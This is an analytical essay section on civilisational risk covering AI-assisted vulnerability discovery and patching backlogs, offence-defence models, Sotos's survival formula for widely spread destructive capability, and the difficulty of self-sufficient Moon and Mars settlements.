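The mirror bacteria case is evidence against the idea that scientists will always develop the next technology they can, whatever its dangers. Unlike Szilard in Bostrom's story, the 38 scientists could explain the danger publicly, because knowing about it does not enable anyone to make a mirror bacterium. It was also an unusually easy case. Few laboratories could attempt the work, and success was probably at least a decade away. A mirror bacterium would have few uses that mirror molecules alone could not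 serve, and nobody had to give up a profitable product or a military advantage.

The agreement will be harder to keep as the necessary tools become cheaper, since a single laboratory could break it. A ban would also be difficult to enforce if nobody could detect violations. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror organisms, which would at least make a breach easier to discover.

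## AI and software attack as a measured race

Biologists could agree not to make mirror bacteria partly because few laboratories were able to try. No such agreement is possible for software flaws, because anyone with a computer can look for them. Criminals, governments and security companies do so every day, so premise 3, that someone uses the capability, is already true. Companies also publish counts of the flaws found, repaired and exploited, which makes software the best place to check premise 2, that defence does not keep up.

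No software attack has come near to ending a civilisation, though. Probably the most expensive so far was NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017 and which did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. That was about an eight-thousandth of the world's output that year, whereas Bostrom's threshold for devastation is a loss of more than half for over a decade. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many people consider the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible, but also that such attacks could in principle lead to disasters in almost every other field. An attacker who cut off power and water across a continent for months could kill a great many people. Nobody has come close to that, so the software record is informative about how quickly attack and defence improve, and much less so about how bad the worst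 attack could be. (AI might also end a civilisation by escaping its makers' control, but that danger does not depend on software flaws.)

### Why the advantage can change sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner would not allow. A zero day is a vulnerability that an attacker has found but the defenders have not. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the number of zero days changes when both sides search harder.

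The offence-defence balance can change with the amount spent, although people often describe it as a fixed ratio. If the ratio were fixed and $3 million of attack beat $1 million of defence, $6 million would beat $2 million. But a country that builds a wall along half its border gains little, because invaders go round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much.

For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe proposed this formula:

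Z = min(N, A) × (1 − min(N, D) / N)

N is the number of flaws in the program. A and D are the efforts that the attacker and the defender put into searching, in units that each find one flaw on average, and Z is the expected number of zero days. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed the number that exist. The second is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides:

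| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance the defender missed each | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero days. Once each side has found half of the flaws, further searching mostly turns up ones the other side already knows, and the attacker's advantage shrinks to zero. A defender who searches ten times as hard as the attacker is better off throughout, and never leaves the attacker more than a quarter of a zero day on average.

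The advantage passes to the defender because the flaws run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that missile defence would follow the same pattern. An attacker can always build another missile, but usually cannot add flaws to a program that someone else wrote.

They treated better search tools as extra effort on both sides, so automation should help attackers up to a point and defenders after it. They called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous because the formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Programmers do add flaws to any program they are still working on, so its defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers write them.

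A third assumption turns out to matter most in 2026, which is that a flaw is harmless once a defender finds it. In practice somebody has to repair it. If defenders repair only a share q of the flaws they find, the number still open to the attacker, for efforts up to N, is

A × (1 − q × D / N)

Suppose the defenders of the ten-flaw program repair one in five of the flaws they find. The attacker has 4.5 usable flaws when each side's effort is 5 and 8 when it is 10, so more searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker. The number of usable flaws starts to fall before the two sides have found every flaw only if defenders repair more than half of those they find.

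### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 security vulnerabilities published that year with a catalogue number, called a CVE (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A separate count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help (Loupia 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*).

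AI models have become good at finding software vulnerabilities. On one academic test of this skill, their scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Some of the entries are wrong. In July an AI system reported a nonexistent flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and official bodies in the United States and the Netherlands repeated the warning with the highest possible severity score. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*, describes how long SQLite's creator had to insist before those bodies withdrew it. Most of the flaws are real, but nearly all of them existed before anybody recorded them, so the count does not mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year. A record year is good news if defenders found the flaws before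 attackers did and repaired them.

Microsoft comes closest to that favourable case. It owns its code, pays people to repair it and can send the repairs to customers' machines automatically. In June 2026 it fixed 206 flaws, which Baba Aissa (2026), in *« La boîte de Pandore est ouverte »*, reported as a record. In October it fixed more than 1,400, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

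It is hard to say how much safer this made Microsoft's customers. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, argues that the number of fixes is a misleading measure because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. A fall in the monthly number would be more encouraging if Microsoft were still searching as hard as ever, since it would suggest that the flaws were running out, but the number rose nearly sevenfold between June and October.

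### Why repair falls behind

Volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone else relies on, but have none of Microsoft's advantages. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives chosen companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs for flaws itself and keeps a public ledger of the results.

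VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger by early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 were with maintainers. In September, VulnCheck had counted 202 fixed and 2,096 reported. In about two months, the number of reports with maintainers more than doubled, while the ledger showed 15 more fixes. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take over 50 years.

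The ledger probably makes repair look slower than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, and thinks part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers. Many reports are also only weeks old. Still, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, and the modified formula requires more than half.

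A company can search for more software flaws by running more copies of a model, but each finding then needs human attention. By October Anthropic had about 29,000 candidate flaws and had checked about 6,000 by hand, and it names human checking as its bottleneck. Software maintainers then assess the reports, and they do not always agree with the finder. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool used on billions of devices, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of minor flaws only in public, where more people can help to assess them. Over 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below the two highest grades of severity.

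AI can write repairs as well. According to Claessens (2026), in *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux*, OpenAI's system found 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and prepared fixes, several hundred of which it had sent to the Linux community for review by early November. Defenders can then review repairs instead of writing them, but this is still slow because they have to be more careful than attackers. Attackers may find it worth trying a method that fails nine times in ten, but a repair that breaks one computer in ten is a disaster. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and grounded flights around the world.

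Finally, the owners of the software have to install the repair, and some never do. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the systems behind critical infrastructure can go unrepaired for years or decades, because they have to run continuously, because they need an old program to stay compatible with other equipment, or because the program's developer has gone out of business.

### What a steady share of exploited flaws means

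Attackers use only a small share of the software flaws that people find. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on 1,363 flaws that year, or about 1.4% of the number published. The share had fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, also found attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI, or 1.3%. So attackers do not seem unusually drawn to flaws found with AI, and most of the 100,000 will probably never hurt anyone.

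However, a steady share of a fast-growing total is still a fast-growing number. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. If it counted the November figure the same way, attackers began exploiting another 868 in the next four and a half months, and the monthly average rose from about 80 to nearly 200.

The share can also mislead because attacks often begin months or years after a flaw becomes public. Suppose attackers eventually use 2% of all flaws, half of them in the year of publication and half in the year after. With 50,000 flaws published every year, they start attacking 1,000 a year, and the share is 2%. If the number published then doubles to 100,000, they start attacking 1,000 of the new flaws and 500 of the old ones that year, and the share drops to 1.5%. Yet they will still have used 2% of the new flaws by the end of the next year. Garrity says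 it is too early to know whether exploitation will follow the rise in published flaws.

The evidence on speed is mixed too. Among flaws that attackers used, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Some of that fall may be due to a surge of new flaws, which makes the average exploited flaw younger. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication in that half-year, much the same as before. But the period ended in June, before the biggest increases in published flaws.

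Google's threat researchers, whose findings Greig (2026) summarised in *Google*, counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, against 127 in the whole of 2025. Their numbers are far below VulnCheck's, so the two clearly count different things, but both have been rising. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting known flaws, rather than to a surge in zero days. This fits the idea that repair matters most, because attackers have less need to find new flaws when owners have not yet installed fixes for known ones.

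None of these counts measures harm. A third of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were in software for running websites, and a thousand of those could matter less than one in the controls of a power grid. Only the worst attack matters to the survival of a civilisation, and nobody could tell from a share of 1.4% that it was a month away.

### How quickly a capability becomes cheap and public

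For AI there is now a data series on cost, though not the one on damage that Hanson asked for. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million with today's best model would cost about $77,000 after one year and about $450 after three. Some prices have fallen faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

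This is the strongest evidence for premise 1 in any of the cases so far, with two qualifications. First, scoring well on a benchmark is not the same as carrying out an attack, and doing damage takes more than cheap answers. Second, the price also falls for defenders, so in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms cheaper AI simply means more effort on both sides.

A developer that sells access to a model cheaply can still refuse customers or cut them off. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in early December.

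Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released the model's weights on 4 November. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the gain, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skill back in. A company can apparently give up some ability to attack without spoiling its model, but most of that ability still comes with general improvement at programming.

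### Whether wide access helps defenders

Hendrycks and colleagues want technology that favours defence to spread widely and technology that favours catastrophic attacks to stay in few hands. They put much of AI's use in biology and against critical infrastructure in the second group. Better tools could let even novices search for flaws automatically and attack many places at once, and the owners of old infrastructure cannot repair it quickly enough.

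Those who favour broad access reply that defenders need the tools too and outnumber attackers. Garrity thinks that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do, and that developers have overstated the danger so far. His company sells security data, but its figures for early 2026 support him. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models should be assessed by how much harm they add to what people could already do with other tools. They judged the added risk from automated searches for flaws to be low, partly because defenders could run the same searches. The models of 2024 were much worse at finding flaws than today's.

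The rule Hendrycks and colleagues propose is hard to apply to such a model because defenders and attackers ask it for the same thing. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concluded that the subject is too varied for a single answer about AI. Attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when, while defenders control the systems they protect and can watch what happens inside them.

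I think the two camps differ less in their views of AI than in which defenders they have in mind. The makers of a web browser search their own code and send out repairs within days, which most users install without noticing. Wide access to a good model probably helps them, because they can repair most of what it finds. A hospital or a small water company may have nobody to run the model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the promised later advantage for defenders assumes that companies invest in defence. If only the attacker invests, any amount of effort is enough to win.

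A leading developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that such an advantage may vanish once a technology approaches its best possible performance, because followers then catch up and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. In software, that limit could favour defenders, because a program has a finite number of flaws. Defenders have no such advantage in biology, because nobody can repair the human body in advance against every disease that AI might help someone make.

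A head start lasts only until somebody publishes an equally capable model, which at present takes months. That is long enough to fix a browser that updates every few weeks, but it doesn't help a water company that has run the same control program for 15 years unless somebody uses those months to replace it.

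## A model in which many people can end a civilisation

Once a developer publishes a capable AI model, nobody can limit how many people use it. Sotos calculated how long a civilisation would last if the power to destroy it spread in the same way. He had biotechnology in mind, but the calculation applies to any weapon that one person can use alone.

### Two numbers

Let E be the number of people who could each end civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Each of these people refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. If they all decide independently, the chance that everybody refrains is 1 − P multiplied by itself E times. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is then

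C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting C(y) to one half and taking logarithms gives the median survival time, y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). P is tiny, so ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, and the median is about 0.7/(EP). The mean lifetime, L, is 1/(−E × ln(1 − P)). Because −ln(1 − P) is slightly larger than P, L is always less than 1/(EP). Other dangers, such as asteroids, could only shorten L.

Sotos writes the hazard rate in the survival formula as EP, where E is the number of people able to end civilisation and P is the chance that each does so in a given year. If E is 10,000 and P is one in ten million, the hazard is 0.1% a year, so the risk reaches 1% after about ten years and the median survival time is about 700 years. The median is the same if E is a million and P is one in a billion, because the hundredfold rise in E cancels the hundredfold fall in P. If only the American and Russian leaders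 could end civilisation, each would need a one in 2,000 chance of doing so every year to produce the same hazard.

The number of surviving civilisations halves every 700 years, so after 80 halvings, or about 56,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ is left. Sotos considered this fast and thorough enough to be the Great Filter, Hanson's name for whatever makes it extremely unlikely that dead matter gives rise to a civilisation that visibly spreads through space.

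That figure holds only if every civilisation has much the same E and P. If one in a thousand had found a way to prevent anyone from getting the weapon, about one in a thousand would still exist after 56,000 years, but the median lifetime would hardly change. The formula is therefore much more reliable for typical civilisations than for the rare survivors.

### Counting the people who could do it

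Sotos estimated E from PubMed, the American government's database of biomedical research, using the number of people who publish on the relevant techniques as a stand-in for the number who might have the necessary skill. Even with values of P that he considered optimistic, the median survival time was decades to centuries. A median of 30 to 300 years corresponds to a hazard of between 2.3% and 0.23% a year. If 100,000 people had the skill, P would have to be between about one in four million and one in 43 million to produce that hazard.

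Authorship is a rough guide to skill. Papers often have several authors because none of them could have done all the work alone, and some contributed only the statistics. Many technicians and company scientists never publish, so the count misses them. A larger difficulty is that nobody listed in PubMed is known to be able to end civilisation today. The count is best read as the number of people who could do so if a method came within reach of an ordinary working biologist, and the median survival time is measured from the day that happens.

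E would probably not stay constant afterwards. If it doubles every d years, so does the hazard, and the median falls sharply. The table starts with 10,000 capable people.

| Growth in E | Median survival if P is one in 10 million | Median survival if P is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 693 years | 6,930 years |
| Doubles every 50 years | 170 years | 330 years |
| Doubles every 20 years | 93 years | 158 years |
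| Doubles every 10 years | 56 years | 89 years |
| Doubles every 2 years | 16 years | 22 years |

If E is constant, making everybody ten times less dangerous makes the median lifetime ten times longer. If E doubles every ten years, the same improvement adds only 33 years, because E grows tenfold in that time. E cannot keep doubling for ever, since 20 doublings would take it from 10,000 people to more than the population of the Earth, but the median civilisation in the table ends long before then.

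Justin Shovelain and Alexey Turchin made this criticism of Sotos in a 2018 draft, which they later published unfinished. They thought that cheaper equipment would double the number of dangerous actors about every two years, in line with Moore's law. On their figures, the total chance of a catastrophe rises from about 1% to 99% in roughly ten years, a period they call the "dangerous decade". They thought it could start as early as the 2020s.

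Their formula has two errors. It doubles the number of actors every 1.4 years instead of every two, and it multiplies the latest number of actors by the number of years so far instead of adding up the actors in each year. With both corrected, the rise from 1% to 99% takes about 17 years. That is still very fast, but it depends on the two-year doubling time, which they took from the price of computing and DNA sequencing. The number of people who can do difficult laboratory work has not grown nearly that fast.

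### Cooper's 8,000 years

The mathematician Joshua Cooper proposed a similar explanation for the absence of aliens some years before Sotos. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) argued that every species that reaches space will almost immediately use the computers it used to build rockets to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then use that knowledge to design a disease that kills everyone.

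The first step fits the one civilisation we know. People launched the first satellite in 1957 and finished reading a human genome in 2003, and they still have no settlement that could survive without Earth. Sotos's model also requires biotechnology to come before large-scale expansion. The second step is much less certain. Biologists have recorded few species that disease has wiped out. Most were amphibians, and the only mammal was a rat on Christmas Island.

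According to Sotos, Cooper's inputs imply a thousand attacks a year, each killing half the population, and a civilisation that lasts 8,000 years. These figures look incompatible, because 33 such attacks would reduce ten billion people to about one, and at a thousand attacks a year that would take 12 days.

The figures can be reconciled if the attacks kill potential attackers along with everybody else. A thousand attacks a year among ten billion people is one a year for every ten million people. Each attack halves the number of potential attackers, so the next takes twice as long to arrive on average. Ten attacks would leave about ten million people after roughly a year. The 23rd would come after about 8,400 years and leave about 1,200 people, which is close to the number at which a species risks dying out.

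On these inputs, an 8,000-year lifespan is therefore possible only for the last survivors. Technological civilisation would collapse within the first year or so. The calculation also leaves out births. If the population grew by 1% a year, it would double every 70 years, so it would stop shrinking at around 140,000 people, when attacks came about 70 years apart. It could then last far longer than 8,000 years. And a community of 1,200 people, or even 140,000, would be unlikely to have a laboratory that could make the next disease.

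### What the formula leaves out

Sotos's formula treats the E people as independent, but attackers imitate one another, join the same cults and respond to the same wars. For a given average P, this clustering lengthens a civilisation's life. If attacks came in groups of ten, only one in each group would matter, because a civilisation can end only once. The hazard would fall to a tenth, and the median lifespan would rise from 700 years to 7,000.

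The same average P can also describe different distributions of danger. One in ten million could mean that every capable person is very slightly dangerous, or that one in 100,000 has a 1% chance of attacking each year and the rest would never do it. In the second case, a society with 10,000 capable people would usually contain no dangerous person, and it could protect itself by identifying the few who appeared. In the first case, vetting would be almost useless because everyone is about equally dangerous.

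P covers only successful attacks, so the model leaves out failures, which in reality would provide a warning. If one attempt in 50 succeeded, there would be an 82% chance of at least ten failures before the first success, and governments would be unlikely to ignore all ten. Shovelain and Turchin make the related point that a partial success, causing a smaller catastrophe, might halt technological progress before a larger one became possible. They add that this protection would fail if the number of actors grew so quickly that many smaller catastrophes happened at once.

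The model also has no separate term for defence. E counts only the people who could succeed despite existing defences, so a better vaccine makes E smaller. Sotos answers those who expect defenders to keep E near zero with the truism that defence lags behind offence.

How much this matters depends on how long the lag is. Suppose that somebody discovers a new way to end civilisation every 20 years, that 10,000 people can use it immediately, and that defenders need two years to stop it. Civilisation would be exposed for a tenth of the time, so its median lifetime would be about 7,000 years rather than 700. But if defenders need 20 years, each new method arrives just as they stop the previous one, and they gain nothing. Judging by the Covid campaign, two years would be fast for a vaccine that had to reach everyone.

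Treating E and P as separate numbers also ignores a connection between them. As a weapon becomes easier to make, more people can use it and each of them needs less determination to do so, so P would rise along with E. Someone planning an attack that takes five years of work must want to destroy the world for all that time, but an attack that takes a weekend could be carried out by someone who wants to only briefly.

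### Who would do it

The record since 1945 provides very little evidence about P. For roughly 65 years, only two people at a time have been able to end civilisation, and none of them has done it. At the 95% confidence level, that is compatible with a P as high as about 2% per leader per year, which is 200,000 times Sotos's one in ten million.

The philosopher Émile Torres has studied the motives instead. A dangerous technology can cause an existential catastrophe only if someone uses it, through "error or terror", as Torres put it in *Agential Risks* (2016). Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that researchers had said little about who might do so.

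A later chapter by Torres, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims such people might have: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to start an apocalyptic war, or to cause human extinction. Many have only one of these aims. Sotos's P should include people with any of them, since someone who wanted only to start a war could end civilisation by starting one. Estimates of P that count only people who want extinction will therefore be too low.

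Some people have reasons for wanting everyone dead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which such wishes become common. The motives include justice for past genocides or environmental damage, ending suffering, replacing humanity with AI, and enjoyment of power. The paper's historical example is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991, but that movement asks people to stop having children and has not tried to kill anyone. The number of people who say the world would be better without humans is therefore a poor measure of how many would try to kill everyone.

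Airline pilots are a more useful comparison, because other people's lives already depend on them. Investigators have attributed about five airliner crashes since 1990 to pilots who crashed on purpose, though some of these findings are disputed. In the best-known case, a Germanwings co-pilot flew into the French Alps in 2015 and killed all 150 people on board. If the world has had 250,000 airline pilots on average since 1990, then each year about one in two million of these trained and medically examined pilots crashed a plane on purpose.

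If 10,000 biologists had the power to end civilisation and were as dangerous as that, the median survival time would be about 140 years. But a man who kills himself and 149 others might well refuse to kill eight billion people, including his own family. If only one such person in a hundred would do it, the median would be 14,000 years. Nobody knows whether one in a hundred is too high or too low, and changing this fraction alone is enough to make the danger look urgent or remote.

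Cowen's point about shopping malls also applies to cars. Anybody with a car can kill strangers, yet most countries go years without a mass attack by vehicle. In *The Germy Paradox*, a series of posts, Georgia Ray asks why biological weapons are so rare if they are as cheap and deadly as people fear. Few states have had programmes since the 1970s, even though biology has advanced enormously. Biological weapons are rare partly because they take skill to make and use, as Aum Shinrikyo found. Attacking people with a car takes little skill, so the rarity of those attacks must be mostly due to a lack of desire.

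GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert opinion to estimate the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The estimate is 0.15% without help from AI. It rises to 1.0% if AI lets another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan the attack.

Those percentages are close to Sotos's hazard rates, but they describe a much smaller event. The report equates the increase with 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. Covid killed about ten times as many by the end of 2021 without ending civilisation. If one in a hundred of these average epidemics ended civilisation, the median survival time would be about 46,000 years without AI's help and about 7,000 with it. The one in a hundred is only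 an illustration, and the result again depends more on this assumption than on anything researchers have measured.

### Whether a civilisation could recover

Sotos counts a civilisation as over once it goes silent, so a society that lost its radio transmitters for three centuries and then rebuilt them would count as having ended. This definition is sensible for the Drake equation, but it makes the formula a poor guide to whether a species ever spreads beyond its planet, because some of the civilisations it counts as ended could recover and try again.

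Luisa Rodriguez thinks humanity would have at least a 97% chance of recovering from a collapse. As van der Merwe and Stafforini summarise her reasoning in their newsletter *Future Matters*, people invented agriculture independently several times, and the industrial revolution followed only about 10,000 years later. It would therefore be surprising if survivors found it extremely hard to do this again, especially if they had some of the old materials and knowledge. Severe and lasting environmental damage could make recovery harder.

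Sotos's result depends heavily on whether civilisations can recover from collapse. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a civilisation would collapse about 56 times on average in 56,000 years of technological activity. If each collapse has a 3% chance of being permanent, about one civilisation in five avoids permanent collapse over that time. The share falls to about one in a trillion if the chance is 50%, and to about one in 10²⁴ if every collapse is permanent.

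Recovery also matters for expansion. Suppose the hazard is 2% a year, near the pessimistic end of Sotos's range, and a civilisation needs 200 years without a collapse to establish settlements. Only about 2% of civilisations would manage this at the first attempt. If 97% recovered after each collapse, 38% would manage it eventually. But Rodriguez's figure may not apply to a second or a tenth collapse, because each attempt could use up more of the accessible fuel and metal.

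Researchers have begun to simulate repeated collapses. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* follows ten imagined futures for 1,000 years each. Every year, technology improves a little and the stock of resources shrinks. Civilisation collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. The chance of a disaster is between zero and 0.5% a year, depending on the future. After a collapse, civilisation lies dormant, in most cases for 20 to 100 years, and then starts again with part of its original stock.

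The researchers ran each of the ten futures 200 times. Two never collapsed, and one more avoided collapse in about two thirds of its runs. The other seven collapsed in every run. One of these, an authoritarian state short of resources, collapsed about ten times per run on average. Another averaged only about two collapses per run and was active 87% of the time. Across all ten futures, the share of time spent active ranged from 38% to 100%.

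In most of the futures that collapsed, the outcome depended mainly on how much of the resource stock recovered after a collapse and how fast people used it up. The chance of a random disaster mattered most in only one of them. The researchers suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards.

This conclusion depends a good deal on the values they chose, which they say are not based on observation. They set the chance of disaster to zero in three of the seven futures that always collapsed, and never tested one above 0.5% a year, a quarter of the 2% in the last example. They also assumed that civilisation recovers after every collapse and gets back the same share of its original resources each time. The simulations therefore illustrate how recovery could work but are not evidence that it would happen.

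People can prepare for recovery from a collapse. The seed vault on the Norwegian island of Svalbard holds more than a million samples, and the writer Lewis Dartnell has set out the minimum knowledge survivors would need to rebuild industry. Van der Merwe and Stafforini also describe a proposal by Caroline Ezell, Alexandre Lazarian and Abraham Loeb to keep a constantly updated archive of books, articles and genetic information on the Moon. Its curators would have to decide how much biology to include. Survivors would need much of it to make vaccines and improve crops, but a complete archive could also give them back the knowledge that caused the collapse.

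## How hard expansion is and whether it protects

The calculations so far have assumed that a civilisation could settle other worlds within a century or two if it survived that long. That is a guess, and its accuracy depends on what people would have to build. Engineers are close to being able to build an outpost supplied from Earth. A settlement that could carry on if the supplies stopped is much harder, and sending people to other stars is harder still. Nobody has built a self-sufficient settlement even in Antarctica, where the air is breathable.

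### Outposts on the Moon and Mars

People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000. The station has cost well over $100 billion, orbits only about 400 kilometres up and needs frequent cargo deliveries. An outpost on the Moon would also need air, recycled water, power and spare parts, as well as radiation shielding and landers that can carry heavy loads.

NASA reorganised its plans around such an outpost in March 2026. It paused work on Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, to concentrate on a surface base, according to The Planetary Society's *Ignition* (2026). Astronomy's *NASA’s $30B plan to build a Moon base* puts the cost at $10 billion for each phase. In the first phase, through 2028, NASA wants frequent deliveries to the surface and a crewed landing. From 2029 to 2032 it would install power, communications and vehicles.

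In October NASA changed the Artemis III mission to a 2027 test in low Earth orbit and scheduled the landing for Artemis IV in 2028, according to KFYI's *NASA Reveals New Timeline For Artemis Moon Base Missions* (2026). SpaceX and Blue Origin are both building landers, and NASA will not choose between them until tests make the choice obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

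Elon Musk founded SpaceX largely to settle Mars, but in February 2026 he said the company would focus on the Moon first. He thought it might build a "self-growing city" there in under ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away*, 2026). Schneid (2026) reported in *Time* that his overriding priority was to secure the future of civilisation.

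In July, Elon Musk said he hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to the Moon within ten years, but admitted the figure was rather outrageous when only about a dozen had ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). In August he told investors that SpaceX planned to build satellite factories on the Moon. The company had just reported a quarterly loss of $542 million on launches (Kovac, 2026, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

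In 2017 Musk hoped to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022. By December 2026 he expected his Starship rocket to land on the Moon in late 2028 and on Mars, without a crew, in five or six years (Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026)). His target date for Mars therefore moved back by nine or ten years in nine years.

Even a successful outpost may never become independent. The United States has kept people at the South Pole since 1956, and about a thousand people spend each winter in Antarctica. They can breathe the air, and aircraft can reach most stations within hours for part of the year. Every station still imports its food and fuel, because this is much cheaper than producing them there.

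### Living without Earth

An independent settlement would have to make its own air, water and food, and replace everything that wears out. Vehicles, computers and robots last about ten years, so the settlers would need mines, metalworks and chemical plants soon after the last ship arrived. They would also need medicines and a way to make electronics.

Keeping a sealed habitat livable is difficult even on Earth. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a closed complex of greenhouses in Arizona. Within 16 months the oxygen in its air had dropped from about 21% to 14.5%, and the managers had to pump more in. Nobody knows whether people can bear and raise healthy children in the weak gravity of Mars or the Moon.

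Researchers have tried to calculate how few people could manage. Universe Today's *What's the bare minimum number of people for a Mars habitat* lists estimates of 500 from 2001, 100 from 2003 and 110 from 2020. The 2020 estimate compares the work that survival requires with the time people have for it. A settlement of n people survives if

r₁/s₁(n) + r₂/s₂(n) + … ≤ C

Here r₁ is the time one person living alone would need for the first task, such as growing food. The sharing factor s₁(n) grows with the population, because many people can use one greenhouse or one furnace. The other terms cover the other tasks in the same way. C is the working time available per person, on average 31.25% of all hours after allowing for sleep, meals, rest, children and old age. On Mars that is about seven and a half hours a day.

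The work required per person drops below this limit at 110 people, who would spend about half their working time on raising children, health care and other social tasks. This estimate depends on which industries the settlers can do without and on guesses about how much sharing helps, and nobody has tested either. A population of 110 could also lose its only surgeon or metallurgist in one accident.

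*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) gives a much smaller number, 22, because it addresses a different problem. It simulates settlers with four personality types over 28 years, and counts a colony as stable if it keeps at least ten people or quickly recovers to that number. The colonists have plenty of resources, so the model tests whether a small group can cope with stress and accidents, not whether it could live without Earth.

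Musk has long said that a self-sufficient city on Mars would need about a million people and a million tonnes of cargo. He means an industrial economy that can make everything it uses, whereas the estimate of 110 people assumes a small group that gets by with very few industries. In 2024 he said that landing a tonne of useful cargo on Mars cost about $1 billion, and that the price would have to fall to about $100,000 before anyone could build such a city. At the first price, a million tonnes would cost more than eight years of world output. At the second, it would cost $100 billion, roughly what the space station has cost.

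The Moon is a better place than Mars for an outpost, but probably a worse one for an independent settlement. Ships can reach it in about three days and leave at almost any time, while good opportunities to leave for Mars come only every 26 months. But the Moon has very little carbon or nitrogen, which plants and people need, and its nights last two weeks, so farmers would need enormous amounts of power for artificial light. The switch to the Moon may therefore bring forward the first outpost but not an independent settlement.

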